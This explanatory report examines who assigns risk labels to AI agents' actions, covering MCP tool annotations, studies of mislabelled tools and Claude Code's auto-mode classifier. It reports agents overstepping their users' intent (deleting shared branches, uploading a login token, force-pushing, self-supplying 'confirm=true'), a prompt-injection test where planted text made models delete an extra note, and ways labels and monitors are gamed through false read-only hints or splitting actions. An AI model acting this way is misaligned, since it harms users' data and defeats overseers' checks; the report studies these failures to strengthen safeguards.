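# Who labels an AI agent's action as low risk, and how the label is gamed

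## How an agent's action gets a risk label and what the label decides

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through steps it chooses itself, such as searching files, running code or sending email. Many oversight systems for agents sort these steps by risk. Low-risk steps run at once, and the rest wait for a person or never run. This saves human attention, but whoever labels a step low-risk also decides that nobody will check it beforehand. Regulators sorted medical devices and aircraft functions by risk long before AI agents existed, and there too the party that assigns the label often gains from a low one.

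### Agents, tools and tool calls

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent as a model that works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In the post's example, a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy.

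Besides the model, such an agent has a harness (the instructions and limits it works under), an environment (the files and systems it can reach) and tools (the services the model can use, like email, a calendar or the expense software). Without tools, the model could read a receipt but not file it.

A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the agent fills in. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, documentation for developers who build agents, describes a tool named cancel_order that takes an order number. The developer has marked this tool as needing approval, so when the agent calls it for order 123, the software doesn't cancel the order yet. It records an interruption and saves the state of the run. Once the application approves or rejects the call, the run resumes from the same point.

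An action is a step by which an agent affects something outside itself, usually a tool call with its arguments. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action. The program records the action's type (such as file deletion or network request), the tool, the parameters, the raw command, the session and the time. It returns one of four verdicts before the action runs. "Allow" and "warn" let the action proceed, "review" sends it to a person or a second policy, and "block" stops it.

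A risk label is the category that decides whether an agent's action runs, is blocked, or goes to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first applying rules that forbid actions, which override everything else, then rules that permit them, and sending whatever is left to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person instead of running. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds an option between running an action freely and requiring approval. The user sees a notice that the agent has, for example, saved a draft email, and has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. Under that design, if a label is one step too low, an action that should have waited for approval can go ahead with only a notice that a busy user never reads.

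Asking a person to approve every action is impractical because people who see too many prompts start approving them by reflex. Most of the prompts would also be pointless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. About 80% of all the sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes classified a call as having human involvement when there was none, so the 73% is best read as an upper bound.

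### A published set of tiers

In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) studied when a small model running on the user's own machine should hand a step to a stronger one. The study required risk labels for calendar, email, file and search tools, which the paper explains with example calls.

| Tier | What the action does | Example calls |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads, and changes nothing | Search events within a date range |
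| R1 | Makes a small change that the user can reverse | Create a draft email without sending it; add a private calendar event; rename a file in the user's own workspace |
| R2 | Makes a change that outsiders can see, or that touches money or privacy | Send an email to an outside recipient; share a file with one; reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to undo | Delete a recurring event; permanently delete a file; delete emails in bulk |

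The tier depends on how reversible the action is and how far the damage would spread. At R2 and above, the small model needs more confidence before it may act alone. Younesi calls the tiers research annotations, not a security standard, and there is little evidence that they improved anything. With an equal budget for handovers, the system completed 82.7% of 52 test tasks both with and without the risk signals. One version got just one more risky action wrong than the other, and the test contained no R3 actions.

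The more useful part of the scheme is that it assigns a tier to each call rather than to the tool's name. For example, an agent can use the same customer database tool to look up one customer's delivery address or to export every customer's record. Only the arguments differ, but Younesi would place the lookup at R0 and the export at R2 or R3. A label fixed to the tool's name would either trigger a prompt for every small lookup or let the export through without one.

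Sometimes even a command's arguments don't show how risky it is. A command that runs a script, for example, looks the same whatever the script contains. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the model that the coding-tool company Cursor uses to review its agents' actions. This reviewer can open the script and search the surrounding project before it decides. It also compares the command with what the user asked for, since a command that is harmless in one workflow can be unacceptable in another.

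### Labels made from names and descriptions

Labelling tools takes much less work than labelling calls, because someone can do it once, in advance. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can write data, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sorts tools into four classes, weighted from 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data to 5.0 for one that makes irreversible changes such as wire transfers. If an agent's risk score were the plain sum of these weights, ten internal read-only tools would count as much as one wire-transfer tool, and a harmless indexing agent with dozens of them could land in the top risk tier. The paper therefore uses a bounded sum.

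*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) used keywords to label 920 of 968 tools low risk, 27 medium risk and 21 high risk. It labeled "run-code" medium risk but "python_exec" and "execute_command" high risk, although all three names suggest tools that execute whatever code they receive.

The two authors, who work at Barclays, then trained small classifiers to predict the label from a model's internal activity just before each call. On test data resembling the training data, the predictions were right 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the model and the method. But in one of these tests, 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 89%, against 90% for the classifier. On a different benchmark, with different tools, the predictions matched the reference labels only 44% to 53% of the time. In one trading example from that benchmark,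 a simple request for account information came out as high-risk, just like placing an order. The benchmark's reference labels also came from a rule of thumb, so errors in them may explain some of the disagreement.

In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) labeled 6,108 tools from two public collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools. Three AI annotators (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) each read a tool's name and description and rated its risk from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical). If all three agreed, their rating became the label. If the ratings differed by one level, the median became the label. If they differed by two or more levels, as they did for 777 tools, the researchers reviewed the tool themselves.

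The annotators agreed much more often on tools with better descriptions. Their three votes matched for 84.4% of tools in Seal-Tools, where the descriptions follow a standard form, but for 45.7% in UltraTool, where the descriptions are vaguer.

A human researcher then labelled a random 150 tools without seeing the released labels. The researcher's labels matched the released ones exactly for 60.0% of the tools and came within one level for 77.3%. Most of the larger disagreements concerned tools whose descriptions left their access to personal, financial or health data unclear, and the researcher gave these a more cautious level. One person is a small check, but the result suggests that the released labels may be too low when a description says little. Agreement among the three models does not remove that problem, since all three read the same description. Li and colleagues also say that their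 labels cannot establish whether a particular call is safe, and they leave the call's arguments and circumstances to later safeguards.

### Who can assign the label

At least six parties can be the labeller, and none of them has both full knowledge and no stake.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets makers attach risk labels to their tools. A maker knows what the tool's code does but not who will use it or on what data. A low label also makes the tool more pleasant to use because it means fewer prompts. Younesi treats these labels as hints that a local policy must back up.

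The application that runs the agent can also assign the label. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an application that approves its built-in tools in advance and asks for consent each time the agent calls anything the user installed or anything that reaches outside the agent's environment. Here the label depends on the tool's origin. The application's developer knows the built-in tools well, and also has a commercial interest in a product that rarely interrupts the user.

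A second AI model can judge each call as the agent makes it, as happens at Cursor. OpenAI offers something similar for its coding agent Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users previously had to choose between frequent approval requests and full access. Now a separate agent can approve or deny actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted space where Codex works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits.

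Such a model uses more context than a fixed rule does. The company that writes its instructions has revenue to protect, even though the model does not. Its verdicts can also be inconsistent. Gomes and McPeak ran test cases repeatedly to find those that got different verdicts, such as an action allowed six times and blocked four, and usually traced the inconsistency to vague instructions.

Users know best what they wanted, but every action they label high risk takes up their attention. In Anthropic's apps they can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loosen the settings over time. Anthropic found that newer users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in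 more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for beginners), so they had not stopped watching it.

In self-labelling, the company that deploys an agent assigns its risk label. The company knows which data and money the agent exposes, but it also wants to put the agent into service, and a high label brings delay and cost. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides a form for self-labelling. The company rates its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 makes the whole agent high-risk.

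Of the parties that label risk, a regulator comes closest to being independent, because it sells no agents. An independent labeller neither gains from a low label nor is chosen or paid by someone who does. But a regulator's labels are also the furthest from an agent's individual actions. The EU AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems into four broad tiers.

### Mislabelling, category creep and splitting

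Mislabelling means giving an action, tool or system a lower label than its real risk warrants, by mistake or on purpose. ARC's worked example appears to contain an honest mistake. Liu and colleagues give a typical agent for purchases and payments a 1 for "action authority", the score their form reserves for agents that only read or advise. A payment agent has full authority to execute transactions, which is how the form describes a 3. A 3 would have made the agent high-risk, but the 1 makes it medium-risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and nothing suggests that they wanted a low result. A company trying to meet a launch date would have the same latitude and a reason to choose the lower score.

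Category creep happens when a low-risk category gradually spreads to things it was not meant to cover, and it can happen without any single decision looking wrong. SemaClaw's rule is sound as long as its built-in tools cannot affect anything outside. If a later version added a built-in tool that could, and nobody revisited the rule, the new tool would be approved along with the old ones. Liu and colleagues advise companies to rate an agent again when its capabilities, tools or context change, because a rating only describes the agent as it was when rated. Test data can become outdated too. When Cursor changed the categories its reviewer should recognise, the team had to relabel its test cases to avoid testing against an old idea of risk.

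Splitting means breaking one risky action into several that each look safe. For example, an agent might read a private file, convert it to another format and send the result to an outside address. A labeller that judges each call alone may pass all three. This can happen without intent, because long tasks are carried out as many small calls. Yang's method records the order of actions within a session and compares it with seven known harmful patterns, which helps only with sequences that someone anticipated. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions may also miss split actions, because Anthropic could examine those calls only in isolation.

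### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a labeller works. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through as safe. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or sends for review.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the labeler has a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. It catches 9 of the dangerous actions and also flags about 20 of the 990 harmless ones. The reviewer therefore sees about 29 flags, and fewer than a third are correct, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor guide. A labeler that called every action safe would be right 99% of the time but would miss all 10 dangerous ones.

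Real labellers can do worse. In Tatsat and Shater's test with 987 calls, 69 calls were high-risk, and their classifier labelled 17 of those low. If medium and high labels both went to a person, the miss rate would be 25% and the false-alarm rate on low-risk calls would be about 7%.

Companies more often publish how rarely they interrupt people. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions that reach it, and that about 7% of chats in that mode include at least one interruption. Neither figure measures the miss rate. To measure that, someone has to check actions the labeller passed as safe, which is the work the system was built to spare people. Users notice false alarms right away and can complain, but a miss may go unnoticed until it does damage.

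## Labels written by the maker of a tool: Model Context Protocol annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves risk labels to the people who make the tools. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024 so that developers would not have to write new connecting code for every combination of AI application and outside service. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) describes the protocol's two sides, servers and hosts. An MCP server is a program that wraps an outside service, such as a database or a search engine, and offers its functions as tools. A host is the AI application that uses those tools, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. The host runs the model and forwards its tool calls to the servers. Protocol documents often use the term "client", which strictly means the part of a host that connects to one server.

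The host decides whether to ask the user before calling a tool, but the host's developer has usually never seen the server's code. MCP's labels are meant to give the host some of what the maker knows about the tool.

### Four hints and their defaults

Since March 2025, makers using the Model Context Protocol have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, to each tool. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, gives the default for each hint and an example of how a host might use that hint.

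| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes can destroy something, not only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

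A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without hints as destructive, able to reach outside systems and unsafe to run twice. A hint can therefore only lower the tool's risk label. For example, marking the tool read-only may remove a confirmation prompt, but marking it destructive has no effect.

The open-world hint is the hardest for a maker to get right because what counts as "outside" depends on where the server runs. It could mean beyond the user's computer or beyond a company's network, and the maker may not know which applies.

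The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but the protocol cannot enforce either recommendation.

### The dispute over untrusted hints

When developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag that could not be trusted. Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if it were reliable, but that nothing made it reliable. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

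The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them based on the information it had about the server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the documentation for MCP's C# software kit, is closer to Hosmer's position, since it tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

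Under the compromise, someone still has to decide which servers to trust, rather than which hints. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. A user who installs a server to try it may therefore also accept its maker's risk labels, probably without knowing they exist.

### How many tools have hints

For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 remote servers for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so their census shows only what makers declare about them.

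Makers had set at least one hint on 74.0% of the tools, but one publisher supplied 45.0% of them and set all four hints on each. Without that publisher's tools, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%.

Useful information about destructive changes was much rarer. Makers set the destructive hint on 65.8% of tools, but they also marked most of those tools read-only, which already rules out destructive changes. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive hint that applied. Makers marked 3.1% as destructive and 9.8% as non-destructive without marking them read-only. Leaving out the dominant publisher hardly changes the 12.9% and 3.1% figures.

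Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own machine. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 candidates and tried once to start each, without repairs or passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. In a hand-picked set of popular and reference servers, the share was 41.5%, so studies of well-known servers make labelling look more common than it is.

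Each of the 194 servers that offered any tools had hints on all of its tools or on none, so whether a tool has a label seems to depend more on its developer's habits than on its risk. Among the remote servers with several tools and at least one hint, however, 76.7% used more than one combination of hints, so their makers distinguished between tools at least roughly.

### When the description and the code disagree

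Counting the hints does not show whether they are true. Two research groups have compared makers' written descriptions of their tools with what the code does, but neither group examined the four hints.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, examined 10,240 servers. They used a language model to extract the functions in each server's code and those described in its documentation, then measured how well the two matched. The match was at least 80% for 8,847 servers, between 40% and 80% for 1,079, and below 40% for 314. The last two groups make up 13.6% of the sample.

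A poor match can be harmless, as when documentation leaves out a helper function, but some of the omissions were serious. The documentation for longport-mcp, which connects agents to a financial trading service, didn't mention the functions that submit and cancel orders. The maker of zerops-mcp documented its GitHub integration as read-only, but the code included a function that changes user information.

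Popularity was an unreliable guide. Of the servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, 3.5% fell into the worst category, compared with none of the 19 servers with at least 10,000. But complete matches became rarer as popularity rose, from 53.5% of the least popular servers to 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. The tools came from 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program used a language model to check whether each description agreed with the code and, separately, whether the two conflicted. If the answers contradicted each other, the model compared the reasons for each and gave a final verdict. The program found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The researchers then checked 200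 reported mismatches and 200 tools that had passed by hand. They found that 8 of the reported mismatches were wrong and 5 of the tools should not have passed.

Neither group measured intent, but the kinds of mismatch Shi and colleagues found look more like carelessness than fraud. The most common kind, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. This can happen when a developer describes a planned feature and never builds it. Descriptions also become outdated when someone changes the code without updating the text. Undeclared side effects, such as changing file permissions or sending data elsewhere, made up 24.8% of cases. Some of these could also be innocent, such as a usage log the developer didn't think worth mentioning.

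A dishonest maker can exploit the same gap by marking a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files. Outsiders may be unable to tell this from an error. Shi and colleagues found a tool whose description said it would ask for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but whose code submitted the order directly. The developer may have forgotten to build the approval step or may have wanted the tool to look safer than it was. In either case, the user could end up with a trade that nobody approved.

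A registry that compared descriptions with code at every release would catch many careless errors, because a careless maker isn't trying to avoid detection. A dishonest maker could write code that passes the comparison or, with a remote server, change the code afterwards. The host needs a safeguard against dishonest makers that doesn't depend on the maker's claims.

### Who asks before a destructive call

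A false label does harm only if someone relies on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues read the source code of servers and hosts to find out whether either would ask the user before a destructive tool ran. They counted a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

The host can ask the user to approve a call before forwarding it. The server can also ask by sending the user a question through the host, which the protocol calls elicitation, but only if the host supports it. If the host doesn't, the specification leaves open whether the server should go ahead or refuse. One database server in the registry asks the user before it deletes a database, but if the host can't pass the question on, the server deletes the database anyway.

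For the server side, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A program picked out tools that might be destructive. Two AI models independently classified 366 of them, with a third settling disagreements, and 269 counted as destructive. Two people checked 60 of the classified tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58.

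The program had missed most destructive tools, so the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and adjusted their estimates. They concluded that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. About 70% have neither a confirmation nor a hint marking them destructive, and another 20% have only the hint, though the split between these two groups is much less certain than their total.

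Another 8.9% have a confirmation step that the model can complete without a person, typically by adding "confirm=true" to the call. In one test, a user asked an agent to delete an old note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete a second one. Four of five low-cost models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs. When the server required a confirmation that the planted instruction hadn't mentioned, the models supplied it in 127 of 169 attempts.

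The fifth model never deleted the second note. But in 135 of 160 runs, it included the confirmation in its first call for the deletion the user had requested, before the server asked for it and without consulting the user. The confirmation step therefore added no human check in those runs.

Hosts do little to compensate for this. The researchers traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts, 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. Thirty-two had no approval step, including all 16 kits. Seven asked the user before ordinary calls, one left the decision to a second AI model, and OpenAI's Codex CLI used the annotations to decide when to ask. On the other 39 hosts, marking a tool destructive changed nothing. Marking a tool read-only had slightly more effect, because VS Code, one of the seven that ask, skips the prompt for those tools.

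Developers of MCP servers and clients often leave the confirmation of destructive calls to each other. The maker of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation step by default on the grounds that MCP clients already control such calls, but most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined do not. The makers of software development kits leave approval to whoever builds an application with the kit.

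Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of these pairs, weighted to reflect the sampling, the tool would run by default without enforced human approval. Servers rarely require approval themselves, so this is close to the 64% of applications with no approval step. The result therefore depends heavily on which applications the sample includes. Adding seven closed-source ones, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%. The percentages also don't account for actual use, so a little-known application counts as much as a popular one.

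Majeed and colleagues found a similar result in a broader sample. Of the 1,714 host applications they could classify, 37.2% had code that stopped a tool call until the user approved it. They counted any application with such an approval step, whereas Yao and colleagues looked at what happens under the default settings.

### What would happen if hosts used the hints

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if hosts or servers behaved differently. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column covers harmless tools that their program had flagged as possibly destructive.

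| Rule | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools for which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse unless a person has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

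Having hosts relay servers' approval requests would help little because most servers never send any. Requiring servers to block each call until it is approved would stop every unapproved call, but it would also make most of the tools unusable on hosts that cannot relay the requests.

Having hosts ask for confirmation by default works far better, but 5.4% of pairs still have no confirmation step because the maker has marked a destructive tool read-only or non-destructive and the server does not ask either. Some of these labels may be defensible, since the human checkers thought the models had classified a few reversible actions as destructive. But the true share is probably higher. When the researchers included the destructive tools that their program had missed, it rose to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

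However, users would see many more prompts for harmless tools, mainly because so many makers leave those tools unlabelled. The 82.6% figure overstates this for tools in general, because it covers only tools that looked suspicious at first. Still, Yao and colleagues counted whether a prompt would appear, not whether anyone would read it, and more prompts would make users more likely to approve them reflexively.

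The calculation also assumes that makers would keep their current labels. Today a maker gains almost nothing from a low-risk label, since nearly all hosts ignore the hints. If hosts asked users for approval by default, a low-risk label would spare a tool's users those prompts, and some makers would probably mislabel their tools for that reason. The 5.4% is therefore an estimate of how often labels are too low when makers have little reason to cheat, and the rate could rise if that changed.

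Yao and colleagues suggest a stricter rule under which hosts skip the prompt only for tools marked read-only. This would catch destructive tools whose makers had wrongly marked them non-destructive, but it would also produce even more prompts. If a maker falsely marked a tool read-only, it would still run without a prompt.

### Risk from combinations of tools

Even a correct hint describes only one tool, and a user may connect an agent to tools from several servers. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of a tool that searches a user's email. Whether it is dangerous depends on the other tools the agent has.

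The developer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Suppose an agent can search email, read web pages and send messages. An attacker puts an instruction on a web page telling the agent to find a password reset email and forward it. The agent reads the page, and its model cannot reliably distinguish the attacker's instruction from the user's. The agent searches the mailbox and sends the email to the attacker.

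The makers of the first two tools could honestly mark them read-only. They couldn't fix the problem by choosing higher-risk labels, because they don't know what else the user has installed. If the maker of the email search labeled it high risk in case the agent could also send messages, users whose agents can't send messages would get needless prompts. Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack using an MCP server for Google Calendar, a tool that runs code on the user's machine, and a calendar event with a malicious description.

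Combinations can also go wrong without an attacker. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable. A label on the flight tool could mark bookings as hard to undo, but it couldn't show that this one would break the budget, because that depended on the hotel booking.

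The host can more easily notice such combinations because it sees all the calls in a session. For example, once an open-world tool has returned outside content, the host could require approval for any later action that might send data out. The current hints only partly support this, because the open-world hint marks tools that might bring in hostile content but none of the four marks tools that read private data.

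### Using hints alongside other safeguards

Hints can still be useful. A company that writes its own servers and runs them behind a login has good reason to trust its labels and can use them to skip prompts for read-only tools. With servers from strangers, a host can combine hints with other information, such as where the tool came from and which data the agent has already read. For example, a rule might block every open-world tool once the agent has opened private files. A false read-only hint would not get a tool past this rule, but a false hint that the tool is not open-world would, unless the host also restricted the tool's network access.

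That is why the Model Context Protocol blog recommends hints for decisions that can tolerate some errors. If a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, it should restrict the network or run the tool in a sandbox. Many developers of autonomous agents already rely on sandboxes and consider confirmation prompts a nuisance. Large companies tend to want more annotations than MCP offers.

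Several proposals would add to the four hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, listed four related draft proposals in July. One, by developers at GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and the sensitivity of data, which could help hosts recognise dangerous combinations. The group can only recommend changes. In late November its charter still listed the same open questions, including whether hints should be allowed to change from one call to the next, and the project had apparently adopted none of the four drafts.

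Another draft, Tool Resolution, would let a host query the server about a particular call before running it. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy explains that a fixed hint has to cover the worst a tool can do, whatever the arguments. With Tool Resolution, the label could depend on the arguments, as it does in Younesi's tiers. But the label would still come from the tool's maker, so a host would need as much reason to trust it as it needs to trust today's hints.

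## Labels assigned by a second AI model: Claude Code's auto mode

A tool's maker has to label the tool before anyone knows how an agent will use it. In Claude Code, as in Cursor, a second AI model can label each risky action just before it runs. Anthropic calls this feature auto mode and the second model the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts by reflex, as the reason for building auto mode. Claude Code's users were approving 93% of their prompts, and some had turned the prompts off. A sandbox is safer than turning prompts off, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need access to the network or the rest of the machine break its isolation.

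Anthropic also had a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In each case the agent was trying to help but did more than the user intended.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep when nothing checks their actions. They gave four coding agents 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that held some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, so the product needs to check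 actions even when the model is well behaved.

### Three tiers

Claude Code compares each action with three tiers, in a fixed order, and the first match decides.

The first tier contains actions that always run. Anthropic lists tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and users can add their own rules.

The second tier covers file edits inside the project folder. Anthropic lets these run because programmers can review them with version control, software that records every change to a project. That only helps if the project uses version control and somebody looks at the changes. In the current version, edits to a list of protected files go to the classifier instead.

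Everything else belongs to the third tier and goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Most actions never reach the classifier because Anthropic labelled them low-risk in advance, by type. Auto mode can therefore miss a dangerous action even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

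### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations because they could mislead the classifier into allowing a bad action. For example, the agent might claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier.

Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

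Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's text or the tool results, it sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results to the input, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

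Anthropic has since restored some of the classifier's context in a safer way. According to its current documentation, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions.

The classifier's rules are in ordinary language. In March, more than twenty default rules blocked actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a review. The current documentation lists more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks unless the user configures it otherwise.

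The second model works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. This takes little compute because most actions pass the filter without any reasoning.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Unattended runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached either limit, but it now blocks the action and lets the agent continue.

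### The March 2026 results

Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms on actions from its own employees' normal use of Claude Code. It measured misses on two other sets of actions, one of real overreach and one of invented attempts to send private data out.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
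| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 real calls, while the two stages together stopped about 40. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions that the filter caught, so the miss rate on real overreach rises from 6.6% to 17%.

That 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. They leave out overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a model to notice too. The synthetic leaks were probably easier to catch, because sending passwords to a strange address looks wrong whatever the user asked for.

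*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because auto mode exempts some of the tested types of action from review.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history on the server, which the user never mentioned. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier counted that as approval for the new one.

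This is hard to fix because every request authorises some steps that it doesn't name. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program expects it to edit files. The classifier has to decide how far this implied permission extends, and Anthropic found no wording of the classifier's instructions that solved the problem without doing more harm than good.

Under the current documentation, users must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action. A model still has to apply these instructions, though, and Anthropic's later published results came from different tests, so they don't show whether the miss rate on real overreach has fallen.

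Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to push code. The classifier checks the conversation for such limits each time it evaluates an action, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that set it. A rule in the settings file isn't lost this way.

### Comparison with human approval

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to look more closely at decisions that are less frequent and matter more to them.

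To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the classifier had allowed.

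The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain why they approved so many, since even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

Another reason may be that the prompt shows a command but not what the command will do to the user's files, a problem described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Of the 290 reports the paper analysed, 31 involved approval of such a prompt and 80 involved users who had switched to automatic approval.

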